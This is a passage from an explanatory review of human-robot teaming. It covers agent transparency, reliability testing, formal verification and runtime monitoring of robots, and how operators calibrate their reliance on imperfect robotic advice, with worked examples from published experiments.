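Bhaskara reviewed five studies in 2017 and concluded that showing operators an agent's reasons generally improved their performance, but that adding predictions or uncertainty did not reliably improve it further. A later systematic review of 17 controlled experiments found an overall trend in favour of transparency. Its most positive conclusion was that transparency seemed to improve situation awareness and performance, without adding to workload, for people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise agents. The reviewers did not extend this to people who only monitor, which fits the weak results from the ground vehicle. Results also varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

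The pooled analysis from Western Australia seems to be the closest thing to a meta-analysis since then. It covers one laboratory's own experiments on one kind of task, so it can't independently confirm the earlier findings. But it adds an important qualification, because a review that mostly counts performance improvements can miss an unchanged rate of correct rejections.

### Complacency

Some critics worry that seeing a robot's reasons will make operators complacent, so that they stop checking it. A good explanation can make bad advice more convincing, and the increased agreement in the Australian experiments gives this worry some support.

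Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied it directly. Their participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while also watching for threats and answering messages from command. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a different route. Each participant got one of three kinds of message:

- The shortest message contained only the recommendation to change the convoy's path.
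- The next added the reason, such as dense fog in the area.
- The longest also gave the age of the report, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, people who got the recommendation and the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than either of the other groups. The reason made them less complacent. Adding the age of the report undid much of this gain, and the group that saw it did not do significantly better than the group that saw no reason. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. An operator who learns that a fog report is an hour old still has to guess whether the fog has cleared. The age added only one line, so the problem was probably its content rather than the message's length.

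In the second experiment, the map also showed events along the alternative route, so people could check RoboLeader's advice. Giving a reason now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Showing the age of the report again seemed to do harm, since people who saw it decided faster and performed worse. Reasons may therefore help most when operators have few other ways to check the advice.

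The effect also seems to depend on what the display draws attention to. Mercado and colleagues' fullest display showed what information the agent lacked, which gave people a reason to doubt it. The Australian display presented a finished calculation, and people had to find the error themselves. No experiment has compared the two on the same task, so this explanation is only a guess.

### Overload

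Operators may also lack the time to take in what they see. In a route-planning experiment from 2015 that Bhaskara describes, people who saw predictions as well as reasons used more fuel than people who saw only reasons. Both groups spent longer at each checkpoint than people who saw just the routes. Other experiments, including Mercado and colleagues', found no such delay. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) report that earlier studies also disagree on whether transparency reduces workload, increases it or makes little difference.

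Sanneman and colleagues propose a way to calculate how much an explanation demands of its reader. They study agents whose goals take the form of a reward function, which gives each situation a value. Imagine a robot crossing a grid of 16 squares, of which eight are worth 10 points and eight are worth nothing. An explanation could list the value of every square, or it could group the squares into "good" and "worthless". The method looks for the grouping Z that gives the highest value of:

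I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

Here I(Y;Z) is the number of bits of information the explanation retains about the reward Y. I(X;Z) measures the explanation's complexity as the number of bits it uses to describe the situation X, and β sets how heavily that complexity counts against it. If all 16 squares are equally likely, the full list uses 4 bits and the two groups use 1 bit. Both retain the 1 bit needed to tell whether a square is worth anything. With β at 0.1, the full list scores 0.6 and the two groups score 0.9, so the shorter explanation is better and loses no information about the reward. If all the squares had different values, grouping them would lose information, and the best choice would depend on β.

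The researchers tested the idea with people on two tasks, crossing a grid and collecting coloured samples. Participants reported a higher workload when explanations were more complex. They better understood what the agent valued when explanations distorted the rewards less, but their measured understanding of its behaviour followed this pattern only in the grid task. The sample task used more complicated pictures, and the researchers caution that even a well-chosen grouping needs a clear display.

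This supports the idea of a trade-off but doesn't imply that every extra detail is a burden. It also suggests that a designer could adjust β to suit the operator, for instance by giving shorter explanations to someone directing several vehicles. No one in the experiments was controlling a live robot, so the results don't show when extra detail becomes a burden for an operator who is.

### Sharing control with a robot arm

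Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested different amounts of information while people were steering a real robot. In their experiment, 25 people moved a robot arm with a joystick while a program guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The arm's movement u combined the person's command u_h with the program's command u_r:

u = (1 − α) u_h + α u_r

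The program's share, α, grows as it becomes more confident in its guess. If that guess is wrong, the person feels the arm pull away from the bottle she wants and has to work out why.

One version of the system gave no feedback about the program's guess. The other four drew a box around the guessed object, drew boxes around all the candidates with a confidence score for each, or gave similar information in speech. With each of the four kinds of feedback, the guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often. The four did not differ significantly, so on these measures people needed to know the program's current guess, but giving them the full list of alternatives had no measurable added benefit.

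Preferences varied much more. When people were putting groceries on a shelf, 52% liked the full visual display best. When they were sorting recycling from a cluttered table, only 16% did, and 48% preferred the single box. One participant said of the recycling task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Spoken lists of alternatives were unpopular in both tasks, probably because a voice is harder to ignore than a screen.

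Trust did not rise with the amount of information either. Only the single box increased it significantly compared with no feedback, and only in the recycling task, where the average rating rose from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

### Measured and felt understanding

On the shelving task, the display people liked best helped them no more than the others did. This kind of mismatch matters because asking people whether they understand a robot is much easier than finding out whether they do.

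Speech seems especially good at making people feel that they understand a robot. In Wortham's experiments, a talking robot greatly increased people's confidence that they understood what they saw on video. Their understanding also improved, but it was still far from accurate. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones.

The RoboLeader experiment shows that choosing a display by user satisfaction can mean rejecting the one that works best. According to Bhaskara, people who saw the recommendation and its reason made the fewest mistaken acceptances, but they rated the agent as less usable than either other group did. They also trusted it less than the group that saw the age of the report. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, likewise found that operators performed better when the interface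 showed uncertainty, though this seemed to make it less usable.

Performance and ratings do not always conflict. In the Australian experiments, fuller displays generally improved both. But a high rating can't replace a performance test. Winikoff's experiment with the pancake robot, for example, measured trust and preference but did not test whether participants could predict what the robot would do next.

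Good performance also doesn't prove that operators understand the agent. The situation awareness-based model assumes that a display improves operators' decisions by improving their understanding. Bhaskara notes that only one of the five early studies measured situation awareness, and none tested whether operators had an accurate mental model of the agent. A student in the Australian task might learn to look for a missing symbol without understanding how the program weighs fuel against time. That strategy would fail when the program made a different kind of mistake.

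A more direct test would hide the program's recommendation and ask the operator to predict it, including in missions where the program will be wrong. Such a test should also include experienced operators, because most participants in these experiments were students, and the Australian sessions lasted about two and a half hours, including training. The students were still improving when they finished, so people who use such a display every day may get more out of it, or may stop reading it.

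## Reliability and how it is verified

An operator can fully understand a delivery robot that still fails on one trip in ten. A good display may help her notice the failure sooner, but it doesn't make the next trip more likely to succeed. To find out how often a robot will succeed, engineers use tests, mathematical proofs and automatic checks that run while the robot works, though none of these methods covers everything.

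### Reliability and related qualities

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions for a stated time. If T is the time until the first failure, the reliability over a period t is:

R(t) = P(T > t)

Suppose a hospital robot fails on average once in 1,000 working hours, and a failure is equally likely at any moment. Then the probability that it works for t hours without a failure is R(t) = e^(−t/1000), which is 99.2% for an eight-hour shift but only 49% for 30 days of continuous work. A reliability figure therefore means little without the period and the operating conditions it applies to. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

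Safety, robustness and trustworthiness are different qualities, and a robot can have one without another:

| Hospital delivery robot | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers every tray on time, but takes corners too fast to stop for a patient | Reliability | Safety |
| Stops whenever anything moves nearby, and seldom finishes a round | Safety | Reliability |
| Works every day on clean floors, but breaks down when dust covers one sensor | Reliability | Robustness |
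| Delivers on time and copes with dust, but secretly films the patients | Reliability and robustness | Trustworthiness |

A robot is safe if it does no harm, whether or not it finishes its work. A robot trolley that keeps stopping is safe only because it is harmless when stationary. A drone in flight cannot stay safe by simply stopping, because it has to act to land.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes robustness as the ability to keep working, perhaps less well, when a part has a fault or an input is wrong. It bases trustworthiness on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Trustworthiness differs from the trust people feel, which may fall after a single visible error.

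### What testing can establish

The obvious way to measure reliability is to run the robot many times and count the failures. The difficulty comes when there are none. Let p be the true probability of failure on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

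(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 perfect runs it is about 1%, because a robot that failed on 1% of runs would still have a 4.9% chance of completing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A hospital that makes 100 deliveries a day could buy this robot and see a failure every day. Stronger claims quickly become expensive:

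| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Testing time at ten minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 weeks, day and night |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 7 months, day and night |

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the robot's real work. Three hundred trips down the same empty corridor are closer to one test repeated 300 times than to 300 independent tests, and they provide almost no evidence about a crowded corridor. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever someone changes the software.

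### Checking every case

Model checking is the automatic examination of every possible execution of a model against a specification. An invented example shows the principle. An inspection robot photographs valves in a room of a nuclear plant. The only way out is a corridor, with the robot's charger at the far end. The robot has three beliefs, each true or false: the battery is low, a person is in the corridor, and the photographs are finished. It follows the first of these rules that applies:

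1. If the battery is low, drive down the corridor to the charger.
2. If the photographs are finished and nobody is in the corridor, drive down the corridor to the charger.
3. Otherwise, stay in the room.

The specification is that the robot must never drive into the corridor while it believes a person is there. Three true-or-false beliefs have 2³ = 8 combinations, so a program can try them all:

| Battery low? | Person in corridor? | Photographs finished? | Action | Specification met? |
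|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Stay | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Drive | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Stay | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stay | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Drive | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Drive | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Drive | **No** |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Drive | **No** |

The battery rule conflicts with the specification whenever the battery is low and someone is in the corridor. Testing could easily miss this. If the battery is low on 1% of runs and a person is in the corridor on 5%, the two coincide about once in 2,000 runs, and there is an 86% chance that 300 test runs would never produce the conflict.

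The programmer can repair the battery rule by adding "and nobody is in the corridor", after which all eight combinations pass. But if the specification also requires a robot with a low battery to reach the charger eventually, the model checker has to follow sequences of situations. It would then find a counterexample in which somebody stands in the corridor until the battery is flat. Engineers call the first requirement a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, and the second a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. The repaired rule satisfies the safety property but violates the liveness property, so the designer might have the robot ask people to move or go to the charger earlier.

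Each extra belief doubles the number of combinations, so twenty beliefs give about a million and forty give about a trillion. Every robot added to a team multiplies the number again. Engineers therefore simplify the model, for instance by replacing the robot's exact position with "near" or "far". The proof then holds for the simplified model, and somebody has to judge whether the simplification left out anything important.

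### Checking an agent's own program

An engineer who models a program may also make a mistake in the model. Dennis and colleagues avoid this by checking the agent program itself. They run a BDI agent inside a modified Java virtual machine that can save the program's state, return to it and try another branch. Whenever the agent reads its sensors, the checker tries every possible reading. This is much slower than checking a model, but the result applies to the code that will make the robot's decisions.

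Their specifications can mention what the agent believes, intends and does. An ordinary safety property has the form □ ¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not". Dennis and colleagues instead check:

□ B ¬bad

Here B means "the agent believes". The property now concerns the agent's beliefs about the world, so nobody has to model the world in detail.

In one example, a robot searches for a survivor in collapsed buildings, which are simplified to a grid of nine squares. The robot visits unchecked squares until it detects a person or believes the area is empty. The checker proved that the robot never believes it can leave unless it also believes that it has found a person or that the area is empty. It also proved that a robot that never detects anyone will eventually believe it has visited every square.

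A second robot lifts rubble off the survivor. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that this robot would ever believe the survivor was free, because the program does not control the rubble, and the robot might lift it forever without clearing it. But the program does control the robot's intentions, so they could prove that once the robot believes a person is at a certain place, it will eventually intend to free them or believe they are already free.

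### Right reasons and false beliefs

A proof of this kind can show that an agent acts for the right reasons given its beliefs, but not that its beliefs are true. Suppose the repaired inspection robot fails to detect a technician in a grey coat against a grey wall, believes the corridor is empty, and drives in. The proof is still valid, because it shows only that the robot never enters the corridor while believing that a person is there.

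False beliefs can arise before the agent does any reasoning. In a satellite system that Dennis and colleagues describe, one program converts continuous readings, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into beliefs such as "a thruster is broken". If the threshold for that conversion is wrong, the agent can reason correctly and still shut down a working thruster.

This guarantee is about the robot's beliefs, while the technician cares about the robot itself. Dennis and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that nobody can prove what will happen in the real world without assuming something about it, and that a model that includes the world hides those assumptions in its code, where users may never find them. Engineers also often trust the motors and steering already, and mainly want to know whether the agent will decide as a human operator would with the same information. The defense is convincing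 as long as nobody claims that the proof covers more than it does, since the camera still has to be tested.

Proof has limits even in very small worlds. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) proved that a robot on a 25-square grid always reached its target, but could not prove that the people near it never fell into a hole.

### Assumptions and guarantees

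Engineers can add the missing facts about the world as explicit assumptions. For the rescue robot, Dennis and colleagues assumed that the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the survivor stays still. From these assumptions and the proof about the agent, they could derive that the robot will actually find the survivor:

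(correct sensors ∧ correct movement ∧ stationary survivor) ⇒ ◇ found

The symbol ◇ means "eventually". Without the last assumption the proof fails, because a survivor who moves might always be in a square the robot has just left. A rescue team can see this risk from the formula.

An assumption-and-guarantee specification applies the same idea to each part of a system. It sets out what the part needs from the others and what it provides in return. For the inspection robot, it might look like this:

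| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera software | The corridor lights are on | It detects anyone in the corridor |
| Agent | The camera software detects anyone in the corridor | It never orders the robot to enter an occupied corridor |
| Motor control | The brakes work | The robot enters only when the agent orders it to |

Engineers can then use a different method for each part, such as tests for the camera software and model checking for the agent. If they replace the camera and show that the new one gives the same guarantee, they don't have to check the agent again. The chain also exposes assumptions that nothing guarantees, such as the corridor lights being on.

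*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists several unsolved problems with combining verification methods. A proof about the agent is either valid or not, while tests of the camera software give a probability, and there is no agreed way to combine them into one level of confidence. It can also be hard to tell whether two methods have checked the same property. Some requirements are difficult to formalise, such as a rule that a robot should politely let people pass when this is culturally appropriate.

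### Monitoring a robot while it works

Runtime monitoring checks a system against its specification while the system is running. A monitor is a small program that reads the messages passing between the robot's components and compares them with a rule. It only has to follow the current run, so it needs much less computation than model checking and can work on the real system.

A runtime monitor's verdict may change during a run. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) uses the rule that a gripper must be near the chosen grasping point whenever it closes on an object. Before any grasp, the verdict is "satisfied so far". When the gripper closes, the verdict becomes "violated so far" until a message confirms the position. If the next message shows that the gripper is in the wrong place, the violation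 is final. If the run ends with every grasp confirmed, the final verdict is "satisfied".

Monitoring cannot show what would happen in runs that did not take place. A monitor can also report a violation too late to prevent it, unless designers connect it to something that can stop the robot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* suggests using monitors as a wrapper that blocks dangerous manoeuvres by high-risk systems. But if the agent misses a technician in a grey coat because of its camera, a monitor that depends on the same camera will miss the technician too.

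### Verifying neural networks

Nobody can test a trained network on every possible camera image, so neural-network verification tries to prove that the output stays within limits for every input in a given range. A typical question is whether a network that detects a person in one image would still do so if each pixel became up to 1% lighter or darker.

One method calculates the smallest and largest possible output of each artificial neuron. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the network reports a person whenever the output exceeds 0.4, it will report one for all inputs in these ranges.

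However, the calculated limits are often too wide. If two neurons always output the same number, between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero. A method that treats the neurons separately can establish only that the difference is between −1 and 1. This excess width builds up over many layers, and the method may fail to prove something that is true. Exact methods avoid this by working out which neurons are on and which are off, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ such combinations.

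*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives the main current limits as the size of the networks and the narrow range of properties that engineers can express. The size limit is a problem for vision-language-action models, which can have billions of parameters. The limit on properties may be more fundamental. A proof can show that a network's output stays stable when the pixels in one image become slightly lighter or darker, but not that the network recognises people, because nobody has a formal definition of what a person looks like to a camera.

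If the network also steers, engineers need a model of how the vehicle moves to verify it. For an underwater vehicle that follows pipes, researchers verified parts of the whole control loop and the networks that interpret sonar images, but currents and poor visibility still create uncertainty. Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and add a "shield" that blocks actions that break a formal safety rule. The shield needs a correct simplified model of the surroundings, and producing one is also an open problem.

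### A robot arm that catches space debris

The debris study by Farrell and colleagues shows how these methods work together on a real robot, which is meant to catch spent rocket stages in orbit. A camera scans the stage's nozzle, a program selects the best grasping point, and a robot arm grips the nozzle there and pulls it closer. Other researchers usually recommend starting verification before anyone writes the software, but this system was almost finished when verification began. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), this set it apart from the other projects in that retrospective.

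The researchers first divided the system into components and wrote 20 requirements. The two general requirements were to grasp the target at the best point and pull it closer, and to avoid colliding with it. The other 18 specified details such as the resolution of the camera's data and the force of the grip. The researchers entered all 20 in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts sentences in a restricted form of English and translates them into temporal logic.

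They then used Dafny, a program verifier, to prove that the two components that process the image and select the grasp meet their requirements. One requirement is that the selected grasp is always the highest-scoring one the program found. The proofs apply to a translation of the software, because the original was in Python and used library functions that Dafny lacks. The researchers wrote simplified versions of those functions. Dafny also calculates with exact real numbers, while a robot's computer rounds them.

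The formal requirements could be weaker than the English ones. One requirement asked for "several candidate grasping points", but its formal version required only zero or more. Any list meets that condition, even an empty one, so proving it establishes nothing. This is easy to overlook because the tool doesn't warn when a requirement is trivially true.

Runtime monitors checked eight requirements against log files after each run, in simulation and on a laboratory testbed with two robot arms. Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. For these, the researchers placed the camera at the required distance by hand, kept the target still, and judged by eye whether the arm followed its path. In orbit, a rocket stage may well be tumbling, so a working system would need a way to check that the stage is still.

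The monitors were tested with one injected fault, a reduction in grip force from 180 newtons to 40. The target slipped out as the arm pulled, and the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both detected the violation. This shows that the monitors can detect a large fault, but one test is not enough to estimate how many smaller faults they would miss.

The monitors were more useful for finding mistakes in the requirements themselves. Two requirements that the simulated robot had met turned out to be impossible for the real one to meet consistently:

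| Requirement | Original value | In simulation | On the testbed | Revised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling distance | 0.3 to 0.5 m | Met | Not met, because the arm's safety mode shortened the pull | 0.2 to 0.5 m |
| Grip force | 180 N | Met | Not always met, because 180 N was the gripper's maximum | 100 to 180 N |

The researchers based the new values on experiments and similar cases. Engineers can reasonably correct a requirement that is too strict for the hardware. But if they relax it to fit the robot without showing that the weaker version is good enough, the robot passes only because the test became easier. In this case, they have to show that 100 newtons will hold a rocket stage in orbit.

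Farrell and colleagues found that starting verification late caused less trouble than they had expected. They could query a working system to find cases that broke a requirement, and split it into parts without much rewriting. They credit the system's modular design and think a more tangled system would be much harder to verify.

### Handing over a table leg

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) checked one task with three methods and used disagreements between the methods to find errors. In the task, a humanoid robot called BERT 2 picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. It should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers set targets of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

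The researchers began with a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely an outcome is over all possible runs. They guessed that each sensor was right 95% of the time, and the model gave a success rate of almost exactly 100%. In a simulation, the robot succeeded in only 80 of 100 attempts because it kept dropping the leg, a problem they hadn't thought of when they built the formal model. In a separate test, the real robot's grip failed in only 3 of 100 attempts, so the simulation was wrong as well.

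Ten volunteers then each did ten handovers with the real robot, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The pressure sensor missed the person's pull seven times, the location system missed the person's hand three times, and the robot lost its grip twice.

After the researchers put the measured sensor errors into the formal model, the success rate was still almost 100%. The model let the robot keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds, so one bad reading hardly mattered. But the measured rates counted failures per handover, not per reading. When the researchers allowed each sensor only one result per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding grip failures and a rare software crash lowered it to 88.0%. The researchers also gave the simulation more realistic physics and sensor errors, and let the simulated person pull more gently.

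| | Model checking | Simulation | Real robot with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 100% | 80% | 88% |
| After the revisions | 88.0% | 87.8% | 88% (not repeated) |

The final agreement looks more impressive than it is. The formal model's answer is simply the product of the success rates that the researchers had put into it:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

Three of these four rates came from the trials with people, so the model's results were almost certain to match those trials. The researchers also tuned the simulation by trial and error to reproduce the same failures. Twelve failures in a hundred trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 80 to 94%. That range assumes the trials were independent, which they may not have been, since one volunteer had four of the failures. The conclusion that the robot meets the 60% target but not the 95% one seems sound, but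 it rests almost entirely on the real trials.

The disagreements were more useful than the agreement because they revealed that the formal model had no grip failures, that the simulated grip was far too weak, and that the sensor model confused readings with handovers. The simulation also found the software crash, which happened once in 500 runs, when the robot's motion planner failed to respond in time and the control program had no way to deal with this. If the crash is equally common on the real robot, 100 trials would have an 82% chance of missing it. The 500 simulated runs took about ten hours of computer time, which is less effort than recruiting 50 volunteers.

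Webster and colleagues also checked seven other requirements without trying to make the methods agree. One was that the robot must hand over the leg if the person is ready. The robot met this requirement all 446 times in simulation but failed 10 out of 98 times in the real trials. The simulation's monitor had treated "the person is ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready", so it could never detect a false belief caused by a sensor error.

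The robot was also required to start at restricted speed. The paper's table shows 20 violations in 98 real trials, although its text gives 78, and the simulation had 63 in 500. The formal model could not check this requirement because it did not represent speed. The trials with people could not show whether the robot would withhold the leg from someone who wasn't ready, because every volunteer was ready every time. Eight of the ten volunteers had experience in robotics, and all ten practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, so the 88% applies to trained people who are trying to help.

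### The gap between capability and assurance

The debris and handover studies each took a great deal of work to check one task with one kind of object. Newer robots can attempt tasks that nobody programmed, such as fetching an unfamiliar object described in the user's own words. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from Brown University, describes a "capability–assurance gap". Capability is what a robot can accomplish and in how many situations. Assurance is the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence in its behaviour under stated conditions. A high success rate improves capability but not necessarily assurance, because a robot can complete most of its tasks and still break a rule during one of them.

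The gap is a practical problem because every method in this section starts from a specification. When a robot accepts any instruction, nobody can write the specification in advance. Quartey has language models translate each instruction into temporal logic while the robot is in use, so that a planner can work from it and a person can inspect it. But the translation can be wrong. "Go to the kitchen and then to the fridge" might become:

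◇(kitchen ∧ ◇fridge)

The formula requires the robot to visit the kitchen, and to visit the fridge at the same time or later. It also allows an earlier visit to the fridge, so if the user wanted to rule that out, a plan could satisfy the formula and still be wrong.

Quartey divides the problem into three questions: whether the robot understood the user, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal map still matches the world. For the second, the dissertation develops learned skills that predict their results along with their movements. A skill that closes the gripper would also output that the robot is now holding a book, and a planner could use this to choose its next action. Quartey cautions that these outputs are predictions, not independent measurements. If the book has slipped, the skill may still predict that the robot is holding it, so a force sensor or a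 second camera would have to confirm the grasp.

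## When people should rely on an imperfect robot

Even a well-tested robot is sometimes wrong, so people who work with it have to decide each time whether to act on its output. Calibrated reliance means following a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong.

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is what people do. The two are only loosely connected. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship with advice from an imperfect program. The correlation between students' trust in the program and how often they followed its advice was between 0.45 and 0.67, so trust accounted for only 20 to 45% of the variation in reliance.

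A person who follows a robot about as often as it is right can still do worse than one who always follows it. Suppose a robot gives yes-or-no advice and is right 90% of the time. Someone who follows 90% of its advice, chosen at random, will be right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). To beat 90%, she has to reject its advice mostly when it is wrong, so she needs some way to tell its good advice from its bad advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore distinguishes two losses, one from following a system too often or too seldom and one from failing to tell one case from another. The benchmark is what a rational person would achieve in the same task.

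### When to wear protective gear

How confident a robot needs to be before someone acts on its advice depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a robot scouts a building and reports whether it is safe. Its human teammate can put on protective gear, which keeps her safe but costs 60 seconds. If she goes in without it and the building is dangerous, the injury costs the equivalent of 600 seconds. If p is the chance of danger, going in without gear costs 600p seconds on average, so she should wear the gear when:

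600p > 60, which means p > 0.1

| Robot's report | Chance of danger | Average cost without gear | Cost with gear | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 95% confident | 5% | 30 s | 60 s | No gear |
| Safe, 90% confident | 10% | 60 s | 60 s | Either |
| Safe, 78% confident | 22% | 132 s | 60 s | Gear |
| Dangerous, 60% confident | 60% | 360 s | 60 s | Gear |

If the robot is 78% confident that the building is safe, that leaves a 22% chance of danger, more than twice the limit. She should therefore wear the gear, even though the robot may be right that the building is probably safe. If an injury delayed her by 6,000 seconds, she should wear it unless the robot was at least 99% confident.

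This calculation assumes that the robot's confidence is accurate, which depends on how well its program represents its own sensors. Suppose there are gunmen in 40% of the buildings, and the robot's camera misses them 30% of the time but never raises a false alarm. When the camera detects nothing, Bayes' rule gives the chance that gunmen are there anyway:

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6) ≈ 0.17

A robot programmed with the camera's true miss rate will report 83% confidence that the building is safe, and its teammate will wear her gear. If the robot is programmed with a miss rate of only 5%, it will report 97% confidence, and she will take the same one-in-six risk without gear.

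### Six versions of a scouting robot

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested people on a simulated mission of this kind. They recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140, although the group sizes in their paper add up to 142. Each person did three missions with the same robot, searching eight buildings in each. The robot scanned every building first, using a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and reported whether it was safe. The person then chose whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Anyone who met danger without it died in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again.

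The robot ran on a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for an agent that cannot observe everything that matters. It turned sensor readings into probabilities, such as a 33% chance of toxic chemicals, and picked the recommendation with the best expected result for the teammate's health and the team's time. The researchers wrote sentence templates that put parts of this model into English, so the robot could generate its own explanations.

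Some participants had a faultless robot. The others had one whose camera sometimes failed to detect gunmen, so that it wrongly reported a building as safe. Its reports were wrong about one time in six. Both robots came in three versions:

- One gave only its verdict, safe or dangerous.
- One added its confidence, for example "I am 78% confident about this assessment."
- One added what its sensors had picked up, for example no gunmen on camera and a friendly conversation on the microphone.

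| Robot | Explanation | Successful missions | Correct decisions | Advice followed | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | None | 52.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 4.31 |
| Faulty | Confidence | 97.1% | 91.9% | 84.6% | 6.15 |
| Faulty | Observations | 93.7% | 87.0% | 81.5% | 6.07 |
| Faultless | None | 77.4% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 6.39 |
| Faultless | Confidence | 94.7% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 6.18 |
| Faultless | Observations | 91.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 6.57 |

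With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved mission success, decisions and trust. They did not significantly change how often people followed its advice, so the improvement must have come largely from choosing better occasions to disagree. A rough calculation supports this. If F is the share of advice that people followed, C the share of correct decisions and E the robot's error rate, then people followed wrong advice in this share of all decisions:

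(F − C + E) / 2

Without explanations, this is (0.742 − 0.719 + 0.167) / 2 = 0.095, so people accepted about 57% of the robot's wrong advice and, by the same method, 78% of its correct advice. With confidence statements, they accepted about 28% of the wrong advice and 96% of the correct advice. The figures are approximate because people who died searched some buildings again, which may have changed the share of errors they met. Someone who always obeyed this robot would have made the correct decision about 83% of the time, which is better than people did without explanations but worse than they did with them.

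With the faultless robot, explanations made no significant difference. People still didn't always follow it, and those who got no explanation failed in nearly a quarter of their missions. Those who got confidence statements followed it less often but succeeded more often. This could be due to chance, or they may have worn gear in safe buildings when the robot's confidence seemed low. The researchers would have counted those decisions as incorrect, although the gear calculation suggests that such caution can be sensible.

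### High trust in a faulty robot

Confidence statements raised trust in the faulty robot to 6.15, almost the same as the 6.18 for the faultless robot that also gave them. This is troubling because the faulty robot was wrong one time in six. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to help people judge when to trust the faulty robot, not to make them trust it more. They suggest that people trusted it more because the explanations made it more useful.

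That defence is fair for these missions. The faulty robot usually reported lower confidence when it was wrong, because its working sensors contradicted its camera, and a robot that signals its likely errors is better than one that doesn't. But people could keep their high opinion of the robot's ability in situations where the signal is missing. Someone too busy to read the confidence percentage also gets no warning of the broken camera's errors.

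People who got confidence statements also felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, rating their understanding at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for people who got no explanation. But a percentage doesn't explain how the robot works, so they could not have known from it that the camera was at fault. Wang and colleagues suggest testing people's understanding by having them choose between body armour and a chemical suit, since someone who knows that the camera misses gunmen has a reason to take the armour.

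They also suggest that people might learn a rule of thumb, such as ignoring the robot whenever its confidence is below 75%. This rule would be dangerous in the gear example, because someone following it would go in without gear after a report of "safe, 80% confident" or "dangerous, 70% confident".

### After a visible mistake

Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that disclosing a robot's reasoning helped much less when the robot made mistakes. Their participants watched a simulated squad of soldiers cross a training course with a small ground robot, while also looking out for targets. The robot sometimes misinterpreted an event and acted wrongly. People who had seen an error trusted the robot less and expected it to be less reliable, however much of its reasoning it disclosed. According to the Army Research Laboratory's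 *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), their ratings of the robot recovered only slowly even if it made no more errors. They also remained less sure of their judgements of its reliability.

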